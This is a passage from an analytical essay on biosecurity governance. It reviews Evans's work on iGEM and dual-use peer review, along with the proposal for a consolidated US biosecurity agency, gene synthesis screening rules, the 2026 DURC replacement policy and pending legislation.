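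Evans and colleagues think the FBI could have treated this as a hypothesis and chosen measures to test it from the start. They suggest structured feedback from community labs and regular sharing of procedures between field offices. These would show whether the labs found the FBI helpful and whether its offices were learning from one another. They would provide much less evidence about whether the outreach made misuse less likely, which is much harder to measure because misuse is rare.

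The authors admit that the comparison with experiments has limits. Nobody can let a security system fail catastrophically in order to learn from it, as a scientist might with an experiment. Governance also involves many people and institutions, with no single experimenter in control. The authors therefore have in mind something closer to an engineer's cycle of designing, building and testing. Sharing results is also risky, because a published near miss can reveal gaps in security, and institutions have reputations and intellectual property to protect. The authors think discussing how a system works may be less risky than discussing particular cases.

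iGEM meets some of these standards. It reviews its rules every year, and it published its account of the Minnesota case. After another near miss in 2018, when a Chinese team modified a fungus to kill cockroaches more effectively without considering how others might misuse the method, iGEM added rules on work of that kind.

But it is hard to know what a given iGEM rule has achieved, because the rules apply to every team at once, which leaves no comparison group, and the number of teams and the techniques they use also change from year to year. Most of the evidence comes from people who ran the programme. Millett and Alexanian worked for iGEM when they wrote the 2022 paper, and Evans, Palmer and Oye had served on its safety committee. They are candid about several failures, but the disagreement over who knew about the Minnesota project came to light only because a reporter had interviewed people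 at the time.

iGEM is also an unusually easy place to experiment. Evans points out that changing a student competition has lower stakes than changing a university or a government body, that each year offers a fresh start, and that the management gives volunteer committees a lot of freedom. A university has few of these advantages, and it can't threaten to disqualify its professors.

### Training, funding and peer review

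Evans's 2022 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* starts from the claim that all research is dual use and proposes changes to the institutions that train, fund and review scientists. Evans addressed it to the national biotechnology commission and later worked there.

Evans wants science education to cover security from high school through postgraduate study, and cites iGEM as a good example of such training. Evans also wants funders to consider security when they judge applications. The National Science Foundation already asks applicants about the "broader impacts" of their work, and Evans would include attempts to build security into a project. This might help a scientist win a grant, which partly answers the complaint that scientists have no reason to spend time on security.

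The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has tried something similar. Its managers set up advisory groups on the legal, ethical, environmental and dual-use aspects of a programme while still planning it. Evans reports that these groups have influenced both the calls for proposals and the research itself, but gives no details of what changed. The main advantage is the timing, since an experiment is much easier to change before anyone has funded it.

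Evans also wants to widen who counts as a "peer" in peer review. The Joint Genome Institute, part of the US Department of Energy, includes experts in security, social science, ethics and law alongside scientists when it reviews proposals. Other funders could bring in practitioners from outside universities and, where relevant, members of the intelligence community. Evans accepts that this comes close to questioning researchers' autonomy and will need careful handling.

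A later study shows how much may depend on the choice of reviewers. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four past iGEM projects each. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of the four, so they are the sort of work Evans wants people to think about. For two of the projects, ratings varied across four points of a five-point scale, even among the experts. On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed on only about five of eight possible precautions. The experts' estimates of how much of synthetic biology could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%.

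One project would have used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and two of the eight experts who assessed it wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts agreed with those two, a randomly chosen panel of five, the minimum under US rules, would have a 24% chance of including none of them. This supports Evans's call for more varied panels, but reviewing more research would also spread these inconsistencies.

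The study offers less support for training. Students rated each project before and after working through a detailed questionnaire about harms and benefits, and on average their ratings didn't change. But a questionnaire is much less than a course, so this result doesn't rule out Evans's proposal. The study probably overstates how much experts disagree, because Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the teams.

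### Working inside security institutions

Evans also has doubts about taking part in this kind of work. In their 2020 article, Evans, Leese and Rychnovská use "co-option" for the danger of lending respectability to an institution's plans. They give the example of peace researchers who advised on international interventions and sometimes found that their knowledge had helped reinforce existing power structures. Even critical research can make a threat seem more real by repeating officials' language for it.

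For reasons like these, the political theorist Mark Neocleous argued in 2018 that scholars should not collaborate on security at all. Evans and colleagues would still collaborate, but cautiously.

At iGEM, Evans wanted students to consider security as only one of several social questions. Students who asked how to contain an engineered organism might then ask about the rights of the indigenous people on whose land someone could release it. Evans became concerned as security grew more prominent. The head of security became a vice president while other committees still had volunteer chairs, and the safety forms became headquarters' main source of information about the teams. Evans had several heated arguments with headquarters about iGEM's values, and wondered whether staying involved did more to reinforce the separation of science from society than to challenge it. Good relations between the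 committees, and headquarters' willingness to support their ideas, eased the concern about security's growing role.

Evans and colleagues decline to judge such work by whether it changes policy or behaviour. They would look instead for more reflection among practitioners, a sense of shared responsibility and room to discuss a problem in other terms. This is hard to reconcile with the *Science* article of the same year, which calls for measures of whether governance works. The *Science* article is arguably about oversight systems and the other about scholars who engage with them, but at iGEM Evans was involved in oversight and engagement at the same time.

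The looser standard is also a poor guard against co-option, because even a scholar whom an institution had won over would probably report good conversations and more reflection. A better sign would be a project that iGEM changed or refused because of a social objection that its safety rules would have missed. Evans describes the kinds of questions the committees raised with teams, but doesn't name a project that changed as a result.

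## The case for a single US biosecurity agency

Evans's most ambitious project inside security institutions is a campaign to reorganise how the US government oversees biology. It grew out of Evans's work at the NSCEB, the national biotechnology commission, which published its main report in April 2025.

### What the commission recommended

In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the security section of its report, the commission complained that the government relies on blunt tools, such as moratoriums, which stop research outright, and lists of dangerous organisms, which work poorly for new or little-understood risks. The government doesn't routinely evaluate either tool, so it doesn't know how much each one hinders innovation or improves safety.

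The commission also found that authority is scattered. Several offices inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. Many of the agencies see biosecurity as peripheral to their main work. As a result, policy moves slowly. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis and 10 years to modernise its oversight of DURC.

The commission recommended that Congress direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. It wrote that "one solution" would be a new entity, probably in the Department of Commerce, a department that promotes innovation and has experience setting standards. The entity would look for emerging risks, fund safety and security research, spread good practice, take over existing policies and work with other countries. It would start with the select agent list and gene synthesis.

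The commission doesn't say who wrote which passage, but parts of the plan closely match Evans's earlier work. The entity would help biosafety officers handle projects that fit no existing policy, which Evans calls anomalies, and test new forms of oversight in a controlled "sandbox".

### Evans's diagnosis

Evans developed the case in *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a June 2026 briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists. According to Evans, the commission unanimously recommended a "consolidated, dedicated capability". Evans's description is a little firmer than the commission's own wording, which offers a new entity as one option.

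Evans describes the present system as a "whoops then fix" cycle. The government waits for something to go wrong, then uses the most readily available tool and gives the job to the most convenient office. It seldom checks whether the solution worked. After many rounds of this, dozens of agencies share responsibility for biosecurity and nobody coordinates them.

Evans thinks a deeper problem is the "streetlight effect", in which each part of the system notices only the dangers its own tools can deal with. The name comes from the habit of searching where the light is best. The Federation of American Scientists paper gives four examples.

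| Mechanism | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Institutions with federal funding | The growing share of research with other funding, and biotechnology outside health |
| Federal Select Agent Program | A small list of deadly pathogens | Other research, whose authors may conclude that they have no security concerns |
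| Export controls | Whatever export rules can restrict | Every other biosecurity concern |
| US implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention | States, and the intention to make or possess weapons | Civilian dual use research |

These examples are a stronger argument for wider powers than for a merger. Merging the four programmes wouldn't widen any of them, because their limits come mostly from the laws and funding behind them. Congress could also give wider powers to the existing departments. The case for a merger depends more on the scattered authority and slow decisions that the commission described.

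### Seven requirements

Evans sets seven requirements for any new institution:

1. It must identify concerns before choosing tools, and keep the two tasks structurally independent.
2. It must involve many sectors in identifying concerns, so that no single sector has undue influence.
3. Its oversight must cover all research, whoever pays for it, from the early stages to deployment.
4. It must have the legal authority and the staff to create new tools for governing biology.
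5. It must be able to test those tools before using them fully, with legal protection for the people who take part.
6. It must see its solutions through to implementation.
7. It must keep revising its rules, as developers do with software.

Evans says that a design meeting only some of these requirements would leave particular failures in place. The requirements don't specify where the institution should sit or how the government should divide its authority, which Evans deliberately leaves to political negotiation.

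Congress would have to do the most to meet the fourth requirement, because it would have to let an agency invent forms of regulation that nobody has yet described. Evans insists on this requirement because a body that can only coordinate other agencies would be limited to those agencies' tools.

### Eighteen months or two decades

Gene synthesis is Evans's main example. Companies make physical DNA from a customer's digital sequence, and they can screen an order by checking both the sequence and the customer. Evans told an audience in Washington that more than nine federal agencies have a part in this field, according to an account of the talk in Arizona State University's CSPO *Advisor*. The government's screening standards were still voluntary in February 2025.

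By Evans's count, basic oversight has taken two decades. Evans projects that an agency meeting the seven requirements would have introduced screening in 18 months, because senior officials could have given the job to one body. It would also have had a prototype no-blame system for reporting suspicious orders within two years.

Evans gives no calculation for the 18-month figure. The paper also does not separate delay caused by scattered authority from delay with other causes, such as the cost to suppliers or the difficulty of telling a dangerous sequence from a harmless one.

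Recent events offer some support for Evans's view that the present system is slow. In May 2025 a White House executive order called for a new DNA screening policy. The policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect only in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Producing the policy took 18 months, even with a 2024 framework to build on. But the White House itself missed the deadline, and a new agency would probably still need White House approval for major rules.

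Under the policy, scientists with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, which is the kind of gap Evans complains about.

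Screening will also need frequent revision. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) welcomed the policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, but warned that screening only gene-length orders isn't enough because scientists can now assemble genomes from short fragments. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. This supports Evans's call for a body that takes responsibility for a problem and keeps working on it, although an existing department might also do this.

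### The bill in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules within a year. The rules would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. This would close the gap for private buyers without a new agency. The bill relies on a list of sequences of concern, but includes a fast procedure for adding to it. It would also set up a sandbox for testing new forms of oversight.

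Section 6 of the bill would give the White House science office (OSTP) 90 days to assess federal oversight and write a plan for improving it. Within another 90 days, OSTP would have to tell Congress which powers to merge and whether that requires a new government entity. The bill doesn't itself create an agency, and OSTP could conclude that none is necessary.

In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) call the 90 days ambitious. They want to prepare options before the bill passes so that the review doesn't become another forgotten study. Evans supports the bill but has compared the problem it would solve to "a fleck of pepper" on an ever-growing pizza of threats.

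Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. A joint letter sent on 3 December urged lawmakers to pass it, according to a Johns Hopkins announcement carried by Targeted News Service. A related House bill was also pending in November, and the NTI article called for Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term. The GES Colloquium announcement mentions draft legislation for the new agency but doesn't identify a bill.

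### What replaced the DURC rules

The May 2025 executive order also gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct agent. If a project might lead to such an outcome, an agency may fund it only after a single government-wide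 body has reviewed it.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research. Evans had long wanted officials to look beyond lists. The policy also requires scientists to assess their work as it proceeds, which Evans also wanted.

But the policy is far from the open forum that Evans proposed. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. That gives them a reason to avoid borderline work, and perhaps to avoid discussing it. The policy requires universities to put at least five life science experts on their review panels but only encourages them to include local people.

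Dropping the list has also made the rules less clear. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a 2026 news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate matters. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will hinder work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

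Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance. The executive order's suspension of federally funded work in this area continues until that guidance and the new review system are in place. Extending the ban to all privately funded research would require further legislation.

In August 2026 NIH also proposed replacing its nearly 50-year-old guidelines for genetic engineering with a policy on all biohazards. It invited responses to its *Request for Comment* (2026) until 19 October. Within five months, the government had rewritten or begun to rewrite its rules on risky research, laboratory safety and gene synthesis. This is evidence that the system can change without a new agency, though the three separate policies illustrate Evans's complaint about fragmentation.

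### AI-enabled biology

Evans treats AI as one of several developments that biosecurity rules haven't kept up with, alongside cheaper DNA and "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. The June paper warns of a "novel agent threat paradigm", apparently meaning that AI could help people design harmful agents that are not on any list. Evans therefore wants oversight to include AI-enabled design. Evans and colleagues add in the February article that tools which once required specialised laboratories may now run on a laptop.

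The evidence that language models help novices is stronger for design than for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. Newer models may do better, and some researchers think people overstate the need for hands-on skill.

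The July policy places few restrictions on AI design. It bans purely computational research, including the design of new agents, only if a country or organisation "of concern" is involved. Otherwise, its restrictions apply once scientists propose to make a dangerous agent. Evans's third requirement would also cover the design stage. NTI (2025) recommended that a new agency coordinate with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apart from the 2020 article's discussion of predictive policing, Evans doesn't appear to have written about AI alignment or AI risk outside biology.

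### Who would define the threat

Evans argued in 2017 that communities should judge how worrying research is, and in 2022 wanted to include people harmed by past research. A single agency could work against this by applying one definition of a threat to the whole country. With several agencies, one might notice what another has missed.

In the second requirement, Evans answers that participation by many sectors is "critical for accuracy, not a democratic courtesy". This justification is narrower than the one in 2022. If the purpose is accuracy, an agency could consult the people who know most about a danger and leave out those who would only suffer from it. The commission planned regular forums for industry and academia, and Section 6 of the bill requires consulting the same two groups. The bill's sandbox would include civil society, but Evans doesn't say who would decide if the sectors disagreed.

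The agency would also have to draw its own boundaries. For example, the commission wants it to license high-containment laboratories, so it would have to define which laboratories need a licence. Regular revision would make such boundaries easier to correct, but universities and companies also need rules that stay the same long enough to follow.

The first requirement is hard to meet inside one agency. Its staff would both identify dangers and run the programmes that deal with them, so they would have a reason to focus on dangers that suited those programmes. Evans wants the two tasks to be structurally independent but doesn't explain how to arrange this.

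### Objections and rival designs

Putting the agency in the Commerce Department also carries a risk because the department exists partly to promote the industries the agency would oversee. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, as one of the challenges for gene synthesis policy.

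Other proposals favour an independent agency. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from the Bush School at Texas A&M University, compares its proposed agency to the bodies that oversee air travel and nuclear power. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, David Gillum calls for central leadership and flexible oversight throughout the research process.

Franz (2026), in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, agrees with Gillum that reform is needed but warns that the growing politicisation of biosecurity could undermine any new framework before it is established. A single agency might be especially vulnerable, since a hostile administration would have only one body to weaken.

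In another reply to Gillum, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* under the title *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, the writer argues that warnings come from observant scientists, such as a graduate student who notices an unexpected pattern. The writer puts education first because these warnings come from "awareness, not regulation". Evans also wants better education, and the no-fault reporting system would give that student somewhere to take a concern. But the student might hesitate to report to the agency that licenses the laboratory.

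*Deterrence by Resilience*, by a Harvard team (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), proposes a broader strategy than Evans's, covering prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Gene synthesis and laboratory regulation are one part of its chapter on prevention. Evans's requirements are mostly about finding and controlling dangers beforehand, whereas better detection and response would help even if an attacker had evaded every check on research. The two plans are compatible, and Beth Cameron, who contributed to the Harvard report, also commented on Evans's paper. However, the plans would compete for money and political attention.

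Evans accepts that reorganisation has costs. In the Washington talk, Evans said reform would need a clear vision, more political will, lower transition costs and less political capital. Evans hasn't estimated what moving the existing programmes into one agency would cost.

Evans's September 2026 talk on using STS ideas in the campaign covered the political usefulness of anomalies and "code-switching", or changing one's language to suit the audience. The June paper changes its language in this way, opening with the lack of a body to prevent "biological threats to the homeland" and later presenting cheap Chinese DNA suppliers as a threat to intellectual property.

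Scholars in critical security studies describe how naming a threat can help to justify new powers, and Evans is now using such language to argue for an agency. This may be the only way to persuade Congress. But politicians who support the agency because they fear China may have little interest in the wider debate about threats that Evans wants the agency to encourage.
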